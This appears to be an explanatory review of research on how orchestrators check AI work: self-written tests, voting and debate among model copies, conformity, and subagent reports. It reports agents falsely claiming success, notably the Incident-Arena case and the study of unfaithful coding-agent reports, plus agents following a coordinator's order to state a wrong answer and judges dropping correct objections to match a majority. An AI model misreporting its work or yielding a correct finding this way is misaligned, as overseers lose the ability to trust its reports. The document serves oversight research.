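Tests and tools can expose errors that every copy of a model shares. If a software library began returning prices in pence after the model's training ended, every copy may still treat them as pounds, but running the program will print 450 where the user expects 4.50. Similarly, a calculator can correct a wrong percentage that every copy would accept, and a supplier's current price list can correct an outdated price that they all learned in training. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), which proposes hypotheses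 but doesn't test them, argues that a model's review is unreliable without a deterministic ground truth, and that using copies from one model family makes this worse.

A test catches an error only if the test's input triggers the error, the expected result is right, and the checker reads the outcome correctly. When a copy of the model writes and runs the test, all three conditions depend on the model.

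### A misread requirement

A café sells coffee at £4 and wants a function that calculates the price of an order, with every third coffee free. The worker reads this as "the third coffee is free" and applies the discount only once:

```python
def price(n):
    total = 4 * n
    if n >= 3:
        total = total - 4
    return total
```

A copy that misreads the request in the same way writes three tests. The last test in the table takes its expected price from one of the café's receipts.

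| Order | Source of the expected price | Expected | Function returns | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 coffees | The copy | £8 | £8 | Pass |
| 3 coffees | The copy | £8 | £8 | Pass |
| 6 coffees | The copy | £20 | £20 | Pass |
| 6 coffees | A receipt | £16 | £20 | Fail |

The two readings give the same price for up to five coffees, so the first two tests can't reveal the fault, even though together they run every line of the function. The copy's test with six coffees triggers the fault, but it passes because its expected price is based on the same misreading.

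Both tests with six coffees show only that the function returns £20. Running the code can't show whether £20 is right. That has to come from another source, such as a receipt, an example from the user or a test that already existed. A copy that reads the request afresh may also interpret it correctly, but only if the original misreading was a random mistake.

### Experiments on tests written by the same model

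In *Verification Trap*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) created shared misreadings by adding a false sentence to programming tasks, such as a claim that a list was sorted. They kept the hidden tests that determined which programs were right. A model wrote 64 programs for each task, and tests generated from the same misleading description were used to select one.

For the largest model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the share of selected programs that were right fell from 85.8% to 72.0% on a set of short Python tasks. The tests selected a wrong program even though a right one was available on 12.0% of tasks, up from 4.7%. This was because the generated tests left out revealing inputs. The share of this model's tests with an input that contradicted the false sentence fell by 18.9 percentage points.

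Adding more tests of the same kind barely helped. For a smaller Qwen model, it raised the share of correct selections from 77.0% to 78.0%, while an auditor that judged the programs without relying on the false sentence raised it to 82.4%. The percentages fit a set of 148 tasks, so the larger gain is probably only eight tasks. All the models are also small or from 2024. But removing the false sentence from only the test writer's prompt also reduced the wrong selections, which is good evidence that the shared description caused some of them. An orchestrator creates the same situation when it gives the worker and the checker the same mistaken task description.

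In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) collected Python programs that models had written incorrectly, leaving out those with obvious faults. Five models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5-mini, then wrote tests. A test detected a fault if it failed on the faulty program and passed on a correct one.

The model's tests detected about 14% of the faults when the faulty program appeared earlier in the conversation as the model's own work. They detected 25% when the model wrote them in a new conversation from the task description alone. Even in a new conversation, adding the faulty code to the description lowered detection by an average of 13.2 points. A copy that writes tests therefore does better without seeing the code, although a reviewer has to see it.

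Line coverage, the share of a program's lines that the tests run, did not show the difference, because it averaged over 95% for every model with either method. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) also warns that coverage measured on buggy code may not indicate whether the tests will catch the bug.

Tests written from the description alone detected more of the faults than other tests did, though they often triggered them less frequently. This suggests that models shown the code often chose a revealing input but expected the wrong result, as in the copy's test with six coffees. Konstantinou and colleagues did not check the expected results directly. Prompts for step-by-step reasoning or self-verification did not eliminate the difference in detection.

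Bugs in human-written software have a similar effect. In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) asked 11 models, mostly from 2025, to write tests for 318 faulty methods from Java projects. One method should have treated two pieces of text as equal even if the program stored them as different types. It returned "false" for such a pair, and a model wrote a test that required "false".

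The table shows the average share of tests that exposed a bug by failing on the buggy code and passing on the fixed code, and the average share that did the opposite, which made the buggy code look correct.

| What the model saw | Tests exposing the bug | Tests endorsing the bug |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed code | 8.51% | 0.46% |
| Buggy code | 2.98% | 3.84% |
| Buggy code and a description that a model derived from it | 3.17% | 3.80% |
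| Only the derived description | 4.50% | 2.69% |

Models given the buggy code wrote more tests that accepted the bug than tests that exposed it. Replacing the code with a description of its apparent purpose raised the number of methods with at least one bug-exposing test from about 45 to 73. This could help when the original request is no longer available, although a description derived from buggy code may repeat the bug.

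*Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025) found that model-written tests missed bugs in human-written code far more often than bugs in model-written code. This is compatible with the other experiments, because a copy may test for the mistakes that models commonly make and still misread a particular request the same way the worker did.

### What agents do with their own tests

Coding agents decide whether to write tests and how to interpret the results. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied these decisions in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, using 5,000 runs on 500 real software issues with six models from 2025.

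The agents' test files contained more print statements than assertions, which compare a value with an expected one. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged about 20 print statements and five assertions per issue it solved. With a print statement, the model has to judge for itself whether the value is right. If the code prints £20 as the price of six coffees and the agent believes that is right, it will carry on.

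Writing more tests did not clearly help. Under the original prompt, GPT-5.2 created new test files for 2.4% of the 500 issues and solved 359. When the prompt asked for tests, it created them for nearly all the issues and again solved 359. Kimi K2 Thinking solved 317 issues under the original prompt. When told not to create test files, it solved 304 and used 49% fewer input tokens. The drop in solved issues was not statistically significant, but the data do not rule out a real loss of up to 6.4 percentage points. The agents could run existing tests and short commands under every prompt, so the experiment doesn't show that running code is useless.

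### Review agents and real bugs

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, October 2026) tests how well agents find real bugs when they can explore and run the code. Its benchmark, CRBugBench, has 1,000 tasks from 98 open-source projects and 800 from two proprietary code bases at one company.

The researchers looked for bugs that people had confirmed and fixed. Human reviewers had caught some before the team accepted the change that contained them. Others were found later, and the researchers traced them to the change that introduced them. The researchers checked 40 bugs and judged 37 to be real defects that a reviewer could have detected.

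Each agent received the project as it stood at the time, the proposed change, and the change's description, but was not told that there was a bug. It wrote a review with its findings ranked by severity. Three judge models then decided by majority vote whether any of the first five findings matched the known bug.

The best detection rate on the open-source tasks rose from 47.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 to 71.9% for Claude Opus 5 in July. Part of this increase comes from longer reviews. Up to five findings counted per review, and Opus 4.6 reported about two while Opus 5 reported about six. If only the top finding counts, the rate rises from about 36% to 42%.

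Performance fell by up to 25.5% on the proprietary code. Only 22.8% of the proprietary bugs were visible in the change itself, compared with 46.1% of the open-source bugs. Finding the rest required knowledge of the wider project or evidence from running the program. This difference in visibility explained about a fifth of the performance gap. The models may also have seen some of the open-source projects and their later fixes during training, while the proprietary code was certainly not in their training data.

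The agents rarely ran anything. Reading and searching took up 75% of their turns and running code about 8%. The share was 9.7% for Opus 5 and 6.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Opus 5 also kept working for longer, so its higher detection rate can't be credited to execution alone, but individual cases show what execution can add:

- In yt-dlp, a program for downloading videos, Opus 5 retrieved about 25 archived web pages and ran the code that was supposed to extract video identifiers. It found that the code worked on only two of the nine livestream pages it tested.
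- In GitExtensions, a Windows program, it installed the necessary development tools and built a small test project, which proved that a required file was missing from the published program.

Other models missed these bugs. In a task from Selenium, a tool for automating web browsers, every model accepted a faulty condition because a code comment and the description of the change both stated what it was supposed to do. Running the condition on a suitable input might have shown that it did something else. In most failures, as in this one, the agent looked in the right place but did not recognise the problem. Agents opened the faulty file in 95.6% of runs but identified the bug in 56.2%.

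The benchmark's largest gain from extra computation came from longer reasoning. Raising the reasoning setting of GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model, from its lowest to its highest level increased detection from about 36% to 57%, at 23 times the cost. The researchers did not test the effect of making agents run more code, so this gain does not measure how much running code helps.

The bugs came from the history of human software projects, so these results do not measure how well a model checks work done by its own copies. A model might catch fewer of the errors it would make itself.

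### Missed defects and noise

CRBugBench counts the known bugs that an agent finds, but it doesn't penalise false reports. A prompt that asked for more comprehensive findings raised detection by up to 5.8 percentage points and cost about 10% more. The benchmark can't show how much extra work those findings would cause.

*CR-Bench* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, March 2026), a separate benchmark, does measure this. It tested GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini on 174 changes that had each introduced a real bug. One agent reviewed each change in a single pass. The other used the Reflexion method, rereading its review to look for anything it had missed. A judge model classed each comment as a report of the known bug, another valid suggestion, or noise (a wrong, irrelevant or insignificant comment). The signal-to-noise ratio is the number of comments in the first two classes divided by the number in the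 third.

| Model and method | Known bugs found | Noise comments, calculated from the paper's rates | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, single pass | 47 (27.0%) | About 220 | 5.11 |
| GPT-5.2, Reflexion | 57 (32.8%) | About 380 | 1.95 |
| GPT-5-mini, single pass | 32 (18.4%) | About 230 | 2.89 |
| GPT-5-mini, Reflexion | 48 (27.6%) | About 790 | 0.91 |

When pressed to look harder, GPT-5.2 found 10 more bugs but added about 160 noise comments. GPT-5-mini found 16 more bugs but added over 550 noise comments, which left it with more noise comments than valid ones.

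The single-pass agent worked from the text of the change and its description, and the second pass asked for more findings without supplying new evidence. An orchestrator could require a failing test, a program's output or a quoted source for each finding before acting on it. This should remove many false reports, but it would also discard real bugs that are hard to reproduce. The expected result of any test would still have to come from the request or another independent source.

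## Combining several copies by voting or discussion

When no test or source can settle an answer, an orchestrator can put the same question to several copies and combine their answers. Suppose five copies answer a multiple-choice question, and three choose A while two choose B. The orchestrator could then follow one of three procedures:

1. **Vote.** It counts the five answers and takes A.
2. **Second look without peers.** It shows each copy its own answer, asks it to reconsider, and counts the new answers.
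3. **Discussion.** It also shows each copy the other four answers, usually with their reasoning, and asks again. After one or more rounds, it counts the final answers.

Researchers call the third procedure multi-agent debate, although the copies usually have no assigned side. The second procedure is mainly an experimental control. Without it, a researcher would credit the discussion with changes that the copies would have made anyway.

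In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared all three using five copies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The copies answered 4,900 multiple-choice questions, and only the 1,048 on which they disagreed went to a second round.

| Procedure | Right answers | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| One copy, no vote | 75.1% | 700 |
| Vote of five | 76.2% | 3,500 |
| Second look without peers, then vote | 77.4% | 4,469 |
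| Peers' answers shown, then vote | 77.2% | 4,522 |
| Peers' answers and reasoning shown, then vote | 77.4% | 7,019 |

Discussion with full reasoning scored exactly the same as a second look but used 57% more tokens. It corrected 107 majority answers that the second look had got wrong, and got 107 wrong that the second look had got right. Hao and colleagues did not test whether a few more independent votes would have done as well as the second look.

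### Seven judges checking code

Discussion also changes how strongly the copies' agreement indicates that an answer is correct. Shu (2026) measured this in *Unanimity Without Persuasion* with seven language models from seven providers, including GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The models judged whether each of 600 short programs was correct, and a full set of tests determined the true answers.

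The judges first gave their verdicts separately. In each of three more rounds, every judge saw the other six judges' verdicts and up to 400 characters of reasoning from each, without names and in random order. The table covers the 291 programs for which every judge gave a readable verdict in every round.

| Round | Unanimous | Decided by one vote | Verdicts changed | Majority right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
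| Separate verdicts | 39.5% | 10 programs | – | 91.8% |
| Discussion, round 1 | 95.2% | 2 programs | 11.8% | 92.4% |
| Discussion, round 2 | 98.6% | 0 | 0.7% | 92.4% |
| Discussion, round 3 | 99.3% | 0 | 0.1% | 92.4% |

One round produced 93% of the total rise in unanimity, while the majority was right about only two more programs. On a slightly larger set of 323 programs, 96.3% of the changed verdicts moved towards the majority the judge had seen. In one case, a judge that had correctly found a bug withdrew its objection because most reviewers considered the code correct.

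Before the discussion, the majority was wrong on 24 programs, and at least one judge dissented on 16 of them. By the third round, the majority was wrong on 22, and no judge dissented on any of them. An orchestrator that sends only disputed programs for further checking would have caught 16 errors before the discussion and none after it.

That comparison overstates how informative the lost dissent was. The judges were divided on 176 of the 291 programs, so the orchestrator would have had to recheck 60% of those programs to find two-thirds of the errors. The majority was wrong on 9.1% of the divided votes and 7.0% of the unanimous ones, a small difference. Close votes were a better warning of error. Among all 600 programs, the majority was wrong on 35% of those decided by one vote and 14.5% of the rest.

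More than half of the programs dropped out because at least one judge's response was unreadable. Disputed programs dropped out most often, so the remaining 291 are easier than the original 600. One model, Doubao-Seed-1.6, caused most of the failures, but without it, unanimity among the other six judges still rose from 55.4% to 95.3% in one round. In a smaller test on mathematics answers, unanimity rose from 73.8% to 97.2%.

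### When one outside vote can change the result

Shu also asked whether a test result could correct the panel if it replaced one judge's vote. Suppose four judges accept a faulty program, three reject it, and the program fails the test. If the test result replaces one of the four votes to accept, the panel rejects the program four to three. If it replaces one of the three votes to reject, the count stays the same. If the original vote was five to two to accept, replacing any one vote leaves at least four to accept, so the panel still accepts the program.

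In general, if *s* of seven judges accept, the margin is *m* = |2*s* − 7|. Replacing one vote changes *s* by at most one, so it can reverse the majority only when *s* is 3 or 4, which means a margin of one. The effect on accuracy is therefore

$$\Delta A = P(m=1)\,\big[P(\text{fix} \mid m=1) - P(\text{break} \mid m=1)\big],$$

where "fix" means reversing a wrong majority and "break" means reversing a right one. However good the test is, the first factor limits what it can do.

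Shu used a fifth of each program's tests as the outside vote and replaced each judge with it in turn, which gave 2,037 substitutions per round. Before the discussion, eight substitutions changed the result, all from wrong to right. They came from two programs where four judges formed a wrong majority, so replacing any one of the four corrected the result. After one round of discussion, no substitution changed a result.

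The limit comes from treating the test as one vote in seven, which an orchestrator doesn't have to do. In this study, a program that failed any test was wrong by definition, so a failure could safely overrule the whole panel. A pass was weaker evidence, because the program might fail one of the other tests. When Shu let the test result overrule any verdict after the discussion, the reported rates imply that this corrected one wrong verdict and reversed two correct ones, both of which must have been reversed by passes.

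If the orchestrator tests every output and decides based on which ones fail, it makes little difference whether it tests before or after the discussion. The order matters when testing takes a lot of resources and the orchestrator uses disagreement to choose what to test, because it then needs the votes from before the discussion.

### How much of the agreement came from the peers

Shu repeated the first round of discussion with different information. On the 280 programs usable in every version, 43.2% of the votes were unanimous at the start. Some of the figures below are calculated from the paper's counts.

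| What the judges saw before answering again | Unanimous afterwards | Share of the rise under full discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from peers | 83.6% | 79.6% |
| Random verdicts with stock reasons | 78.2% | 69% |
| Peers' real verdicts | 89.6% | 91.5% |
| Peers' real verdicts and reasoning | 93.9% | 100% |

Most of the agreement also appeared when judges took a second look without seeing their peers' verdicts. Conformity means changing an answer to match peers rather than because of evidence. It can't explain all of the 96.3% of changes that followed the displayed majority, because many dissenting judges would have moved to the majority's verdict without knowing what it was. They were often right to do so, since the majority was right on 160 of the 176 divided programs.

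The random verdicts are weaker evidence of conformity than they seem. Each had an 82% chance of being "correct", so the majority of six was "correct" about 99% of the time, ignoring ties. Shu found that 89.5% of the changes in that condition followed the random majority, and concluded that judges follow whatever verdicts they are shown. The 89.5% shows little more than that most judges who changed their verdict changed it to "correct", which they might have done anyway.

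### Discussion among copies

Shu used different models as judges. The rule about margins applies to any panel with an odd number of votes, but copies of one model may not converge by the same amount. Copies tend to share errors, so they probably start with less useful disagreement.

Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, did use copies. Three copies of a small open model answered questions on knowledge, morality and safety, then spent three rounds either discussing the questions or reconsidering them alone. The researchers repeated this with three models. They also ran a smaller set of questions for more rounds. The last two rows of the table give the effective number of votes after those rounds, on questions where the copies disagreed at first.

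| Result | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after discussion, compared with the first vote | +1.2 points | +0.5 points (not significant) | +1.2 points |
| Unanimous wrong answers, compared with reconsidering alone | +3.1 points | +7.4 points | +3.6 points |
| Effective votes, reconsidering alone | 2.10 | 1.70 | 1.77 |
| Effective votes, after discussion | 1.02 | 1.07 | 1.02 |

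When the first majority was wrong, 76% of discussions ended with all three copies agreeing on that wrong answer, for both Qwen and Llama. When the copies reconsidered alone, this happened 54% of the time for Qwen and 43% for Llama. Part of the agreement on wrong answers therefore comes from the model rather than the discussion, since some copies share the error from the start.

Peers mattered more here than in Shu's experiment. On questions that had divided the copies, 94–99% of groups were unanimous after the longer discussions, compared with about 36% of groups whose copies reconsidered alone. One possible reason is that Batra and colleagues sampled answers with a good deal of randomness, which can keep copies working alone in disagreement, whereas Shu used the least random setting. The tasks also differed, so we can't tell from these two studies how much a second look contributes in general.

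Batra and colleagues also examined when a copy settles on a new answer. They took copies that changed their answer after reading their peers' messages, and forced them to answer right after reading, before they wrote any reasoning. In Qwen, 65.4% of these copies already gave the answer they would later write, compared with 22.3% of copies that changed their answer while reconsidering alone. The explanation a copy writes when it changes its answer may therefore come after the decision, so it is poor evidence that the copy checked the argument.

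In Qwen, a peer's reasoning without its final answer moved the receiving copy about twice as far towards the peer's answer as the bare answer did. This is compatible with Shu's finding that real verdicts without reasoning produced nearly all of the agreement, because most of that agreement arose even without peers.

Persuasive reasoning can also be wrong. Hao and colleagues showed models a wrong answer from one peer, on questions chosen because GPT-4o seemed susceptible. GPT-4o adopted the wrong answer 64.4% of the time when it was given alone, and 87.0% of the time when it came with a plausible false argument. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the rates were 20.0% and 37.2%.

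### Conformity and ordinary revision

To separate conformity from ordinary revision, Hao and colleagues gave each GPT-4o copy the same starting answer under three conditions: no peers, peers' answers, and peers' answers with reasoning. They counted a switch to a peer's answer as conformity only if the copy kept its starting answer when it reconsidered alone.

On the questions that divided the copies, 37% of answers changed without any peers. Of the answers that stayed the same, 29.3% then changed to match a peer. Those 960 changes went in every direction:

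- 349 turned a wrong answer into a right one;
- 295 turned a right answer into a wrong one;
- 316 replaced one wrong answer with another.

Under this definition, conformity did slightly more good than harm. Peers can only help if one of them has the right answer, but of the copies that were wrong and kept their answer when alone, 49% had no such peer, and only 11% faced a majority that was right.

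Models change some of their answers even without peers, and a researcher who ignores this can easily mistake an unstable model for a conformist one. The rate depends on the model and the prompt. Without peers, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12% of its answers and Qwen3-Plus changed 74%. In a separate test, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when simply asked to answer again and 16.7% when asked to reconsider.

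### What a model represents when it gives in

A model that joins the majority may still be computing part of the answer it abandoned. *Silent Dissent* (Ni and Zou, 2026) tested this with questions that need an unstated intermediate fact. For example, to name the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands, a model has to work out that the country is Spain. The model first answered correctly on its own. Three scripted peers then gave the same wrong answer, such as Rome, and the model answered again.

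The researchers looked for the intermediate fact in the model's activations, using a method that estimates which words the model is close to producing. Their score was how often the fact, such as "Spain", ranked among the top 100 words, minus how often an unrelated country did. Among answers where the model gave in, the score was 0.85 for Qwen3.5-4B, 0.22 for Qwen3.6-27B, 0.24 for Gemma-4-E4B and 0.03 for Llama-3.1-8B. When they hid the model's earlier answer, the score was at least 0.25 in all four models, so the models had not simply copied the fact from that answer.

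This doesn't mean that the model privately believes its first answer, and Ni and Zou describe the fact only as represented. When they strengthened the fact inside the models, the original answer returned in up to 41% of cases for Qwen3.5-4B and 19% for Qwen3.6-27B, compared with 8% and 9% when they strengthened an unrelated fact. Strengthening the fact had no effect in the other two models.

When three copies of a model discussed questions freely, the most common answer they stated after one round was at least as accurate as the most common answer inferred from their activations.

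Hiding the earlier answer changed how often the models gave in, and every time a model gave in, it replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

| Model | Gave in, earlier answer visible | Gave in, earlier answer hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 89% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 73% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 36% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 71% |

An orchestrator that starts a new conversation each round and passes on only the peers' answers may make some models much easier to sway.

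### Experts, leads and anonymous peers

Batra and colleagues tested how readily a copy defers to a peer. They described the peer as either a professor or a member of the public, with a strong, poor or unknown record on similar questions, and measured the odds that the copy would choose the peer's answer over its own earlier one. The table converts their results into multiples of those odds.

| Change in the description | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
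|---|---|---|---|
| From a poor record to a strong one | × 1.8 | × 2.4 | × 6.7 |
| From member of the public to professor | × 1.1 | × 1.0 | × 2.2 |
| From no description to professor with a poor record | × 0.8 | × 0.4 | × 0.4 |

The stated track record influenced every model more than the title did, which is sensible if the record is true. But copies with the same weights and similar prompts have much the same track record, so an orchestrator that calls one of them the expert gives its answer extra influence with no reason to think it is more accurate.

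A lead can also give orders. In one of Ni and Zou's control conditions, a coordinator told the agents to state a particular wrong answer whatever they believed, and they complied almost every time. This measures obedience to an instruction, not how far copies defer to a lead that gives an opinion and leaves them free to disagree. Until someone tests this deference, an orchestrator that needs independent answers has good reason to collect them before giving its own.

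Removing names stops judges from deferring to a title or a well-known model, but they can still converge on the same verdict. Shu's judges never knew which model had written which verdict, and they still became almost unanimous in one round. Hao and colleagues list anonymisation among the remedies that other researchers have examined, but neither study compares named peers with anonymous ones.

A copy is also more likely to choose an answer that is labelled as its own. When Batra and colleagues swapped that label between two texts, the odds of choosing the newly labelled one rose by a factor of 2.1 in Qwen, 3.0 in Llama and 3.7 in Gemma. Moving the text to another place in the prompt had almost no effect. Listing all the answers without labels would remove the label's effect. That could help a copy that started out wrong, but Ni and Zou's results for hidden answers suggest it could also make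 a copy that started out right give in more easily.

### When discussion helps

The case for discussion goes back to a 2023 paper by Du and colleagues, *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*. They had several instances of a model read each other's answers and revise their own over several rounds, and reported that this gave more accurate facts and better reasoning than a single instance did. Later researchers reported gains in mathematics, fact-checking and medical decisions. But much of the gain seems to come from having several answers rather than from discussing them. Huang and colleagues found that a plain vote beat discussion when both used nine responses, and Hao and colleagues cite similar findings from 2025.

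*Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025) reports some of the largest recent gains, using puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, knaves, who always lie, and spies, who may do either. Teams, mostly of three agents, had to work out each character's role from the characters' statements. The agents first answered separately, then discussed one character at a time, and finally voted on each role.

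| Characters in the puzzle | Solved by the first vote | Solved after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 17.3% | 69.3% |
| 6 | 6.0% | 46.7% |
| 8 | 3.3% | 36.0% |

These puzzles suit discussion because an agent can check a proposed role against the statements. But the experiment didn't test whether agents would improve by reconsidering their answers alone. The discussion also made the agents work through the puzzle one character at a time, which might have helped an agent working alone, and a stronger model could break ties in the final vote. The table is good evidence that the whole procedure works on these puzzles, but it can't show how much the exchange of arguments contributed.

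Wu and colleagues also found that agents that began a round in a correct majority ended it correct more than 97% of the time. Agents that began in a wrong majority ended the round correct much less often. Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 34.4% of cases, GPT-5 mini in 30.0%, and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in 3.6% in one of the teams. These recoveries had the strongest positive association with the final score.

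Two of the teams consisted of copies, and the three copies of GPT-5 nano beat the three copies of the weaker GPT-4.1 mini at every puzzle size. A team of three different strong models did slightly better than the GPT-5 nano copies, but its other members may simply have been better at the puzzles. After the researchers controlled for initial accuracy and other factors, teams tended to end with higher accuracy when their first answers had no clear majority. A second pass through the discussion had no detectable effect.

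A correct minority is more likely to prevail when it has more than one member. Hao and colleagues gave a GPT-4o copy four constructed peer answers and varied how many were right.

| Right answers among four peers | Copy's accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5.6% |
| 1 | 14.0% |
| 2 | 61.2% |
| 3 | 89.2% |

Discussion helped a little when one copy started with the right answer and three with wrong ones, and a lot when two started right and two wrong. But the copies were not only counting how many others gave each answer. Among copies whose first answers had equal support, those that started out wrong switched to a right answer 33% of the time, while those that started out right switched to a wrong one 24% of the time.

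In Batra and colleagues' experiment, groups that began split two to one and became unanimous chose the original majority's answer 73–83% of the time. The rest adopted the minority's answer or a new one. Of the Llama groups that reached the right answer, 36% had not started with a majority for it. For Qwen and Gemma, groups that reached the right answer had adopted the original majority's answer about as often as groups that reached a wrong one.

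### Rules for overturning a majority

If the minority is sometimes right, an orchestrator could try to detect those cases and overrule the vote. In *Minority Sentinel*, He, Qiao and colleagues (2026) had three models from different companies discuss 1,754 questions for two rounds, each in an assigned role, such as an auditor who resists conformity. The models still split two to one on 686 questions (39.1%), far more often than Shu's judges, so discussion doesn't always remove disagreement. The experiment doesn't show whether the roles, the different models or the questions caused the disagreement.

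The minority was right in 175 of the 686 splits. The majority vote scored 74.3%, and a perfect rule for choosing between majority and minority would have scored 84.3%. But a rule that sometimes picks the minority improves on the majority vote only if it corrects wrong answers more often than it replaces right ones.

A language model that read the whole discussion and decided whether to overturn the majority failed this test. By Shu's account, only 42.7% of its reversals were corrections, and the model lowered the overall score by 1.37 points. Those figures imply that it corrected about 70 wrong answers and changed about 94 correct answers to wrong ones.

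He and colleagues did better with a small statistical classifier trained on 22 features of each discussion, such as whether the minority kept its position and whether it added new arguments. The classifier reversed a vote only when it estimated the minority's chance of being right to be above a threshold. Of its reversals, 81.2% corrected a wrong answer, and it raised the score on all six sets of questions.

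The classifier may help less elsewhere. The researchers set a separate threshold for each set of questions, choosing the value that gave the largest gain on predictions for questions held out of training. If the reported gains come from those same predictions, they are too high. The classifier also needs labelled examples, and it relies partly on a language model, because GPT-4o rated the arguments to produce eight of the 22 features. With three copies of one model, the minority might be right less often, and the patterns the classifier learned might not hold.

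Hao and colleagues tried to stop copies with correct minority answers from switching before the vote. They predicted which copies were most likely to adopt a peer's answer and told the top fifth to think independently. In that group, harmful switches fell by 1.4 points and beneficial ones by 2.1 points, with no detectable change in accuracy. When the researchers used the known answers to pick copies that had started out right, the same kind of instruction raised accuracy by 14.6 points among those most at risk. An orchestrator without the known answers would need other evidence of which copies were right to make that selection.

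## An orchestrator checking its subagents

An orchestrator usually gives each subagent a different part of a job, whereas copies that vote or hold a discussion all answer the same question. The orchestrator therefore has no second answer to compare with the first, and has to judge each part from what the subagent returns, which is often just a short report.

### One delegated task from start to finish

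Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Delegation*, followed individual facts through this process. They asked models for facts such as the release years of books, and compared a single agent that searched the web with an orchestrator that delegated the searches to copies of itself and received only their final answers.

One of the titles was *The Calamity Club*, a novel published in 2026. The model was GPT-5.

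| Stage | What happened | What the orchestrator saw |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The user listed several titles and asked for their release years | The whole request |
| Instruction | The orchestrator asked a subagent about the most notable film or short film with this title | Its own instruction |
| Search | The search results showed the 2026 novel three times | Nothing |
| Report | The subagent guessed 1913 | The final answer |
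| Merged answer | The orchestrator gave 1913 as the release year | Its own answer |

The evidence that could have corrected the mistake was only in the subagent's context. A single agent can also make a wrong guess about a title, but it then reads the search results itself. For books published after its training data ended, GPT-5 got 91% of the years right when it searched directly and 60% when it had to delegate. Across four models and four kinds of fact, delegation lowered average accuracy on newer facts from 75% to 66%, while accuracy on older facts stayed at 77%.

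The orchestrator also didn't see failed searches. When a website blocked access, single agents got about 73% of the affected items right, compared with 54% for orchestrators that had to delegate. Telling subagents to report such failures helped only a little.

Orchestrators challenged 3.2% of all answers about newer facts but only 0.2% of the right ones, so their challenges were usually justified. But if about a third of the answers were wrong, as the final scores suggest, they challenged only about one wrong answer in eleven. They more often sent the same task out again, doing so for 8.6% of all answers and 8.8% of the right ones, so repeating a task didn't indicate that they had spotted an error.

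*Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (2026) reports a more favourable result for copies. When the subagent was the same strong model as the orchestrator, the error rate matched the strong model's when it worked alone. When the subagent was weaker, only 96 of its 180 summaries kept the source of a doubtful claim, and the orchestrator often adopted the claim. The result for copies may be better than GPT-5's because the subagents in this test were reading a stored record, while GPT-5 had to describe books it had no information about.

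### What a worker reports and what is true

A report can be wrong in two directions:

| | The task is done | The task is not done |
|---|---|---|
| The worker reports success | True success | False success |
| The worker reports failure | False failure | Honest failure |

False success does the most obvious damage, because the orchestrator builds on work that doesn't exist or doesn't function. False failure wastes good work or makes the orchestrator abandon a task it could have finished. Honest failure is useful, since the orchestrator can try another method.

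*When the Consumer Is an Agent* (2026) describes 56 trials in which the agents' work had to take effect by a deadline. The work met this requirement in 33 trials. The agents reported completion in 24 of those, but also in 21 of the 23 trials that missed the deadline. So only 53% of the completion reports were true, lower than the 59% success rate over all trials. Before 20 of the 21 false reports, the agent had looked at the result at least once.

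A judge that read the transcripts accepted none of the 23 failures, but it accepted only 13 of the 33 successes. In a second set of trials, on deleting data, it accepted none of the 56 deletions, although 40 had succeeded. An orchestrator that used this judge would avoid counting failures as successes, but it would also treat most successful work as unfinished.

An agent can make a false report based on a real observation. In a stress test for *Incident-Arena* (2026), agents had to repair a database while a hidden process restored the fault about once a second. Eleven of the 17 agents reported that they had fixed the database, each after making a test entry that worked in the moment before the fault returned. The other six correctly reported that they had failed. A check of the database's final state rejected all 11 false reports.

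Claims of failure need a different check from claims of success, because tests can show that finished work is faulty but not that no solution exists. *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* (Wang, Paulsen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tests the work when a worker reports "done", but asks a person when a worker reports that the task is impossible. In one case, a worker claimed that it could not remove the unsafe parts of a program, and the user suggested another approach.

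### Reading the report against the record

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) examined 435 reports from developers' real conversations with coding agents. They found that 37% contained at least one unfaithful claim, meaning one that the record of the work contradicted or did not support. The term does not imply that the agent meant to deceive.

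To classify such claims, they also collected 339 that agents had withdrawn or corrected after a user objected. Of these, 69% overstated success. In one case, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done", but it had pushed to the wrong place, so the user's pull request had not changed. The tests had really passed, so an orchestrator that saw only the report and the test results would have had little reason to doubt the agent.

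Yang and colleagues tested whether GPT-6 Astra could find the unfaithful claims when it had both the report and the record of the work. One version was simply asked whether the report contained any. The other, FaithDetector, used the researchers' classification to check observations, sources, completeness and explanations. The rates below are for individual claims.

| Method | Catch rate | False alarm rate |
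|---|---|---|
| Simple question | 60% | 4% |
| FaithDetector | 87% | 2% |

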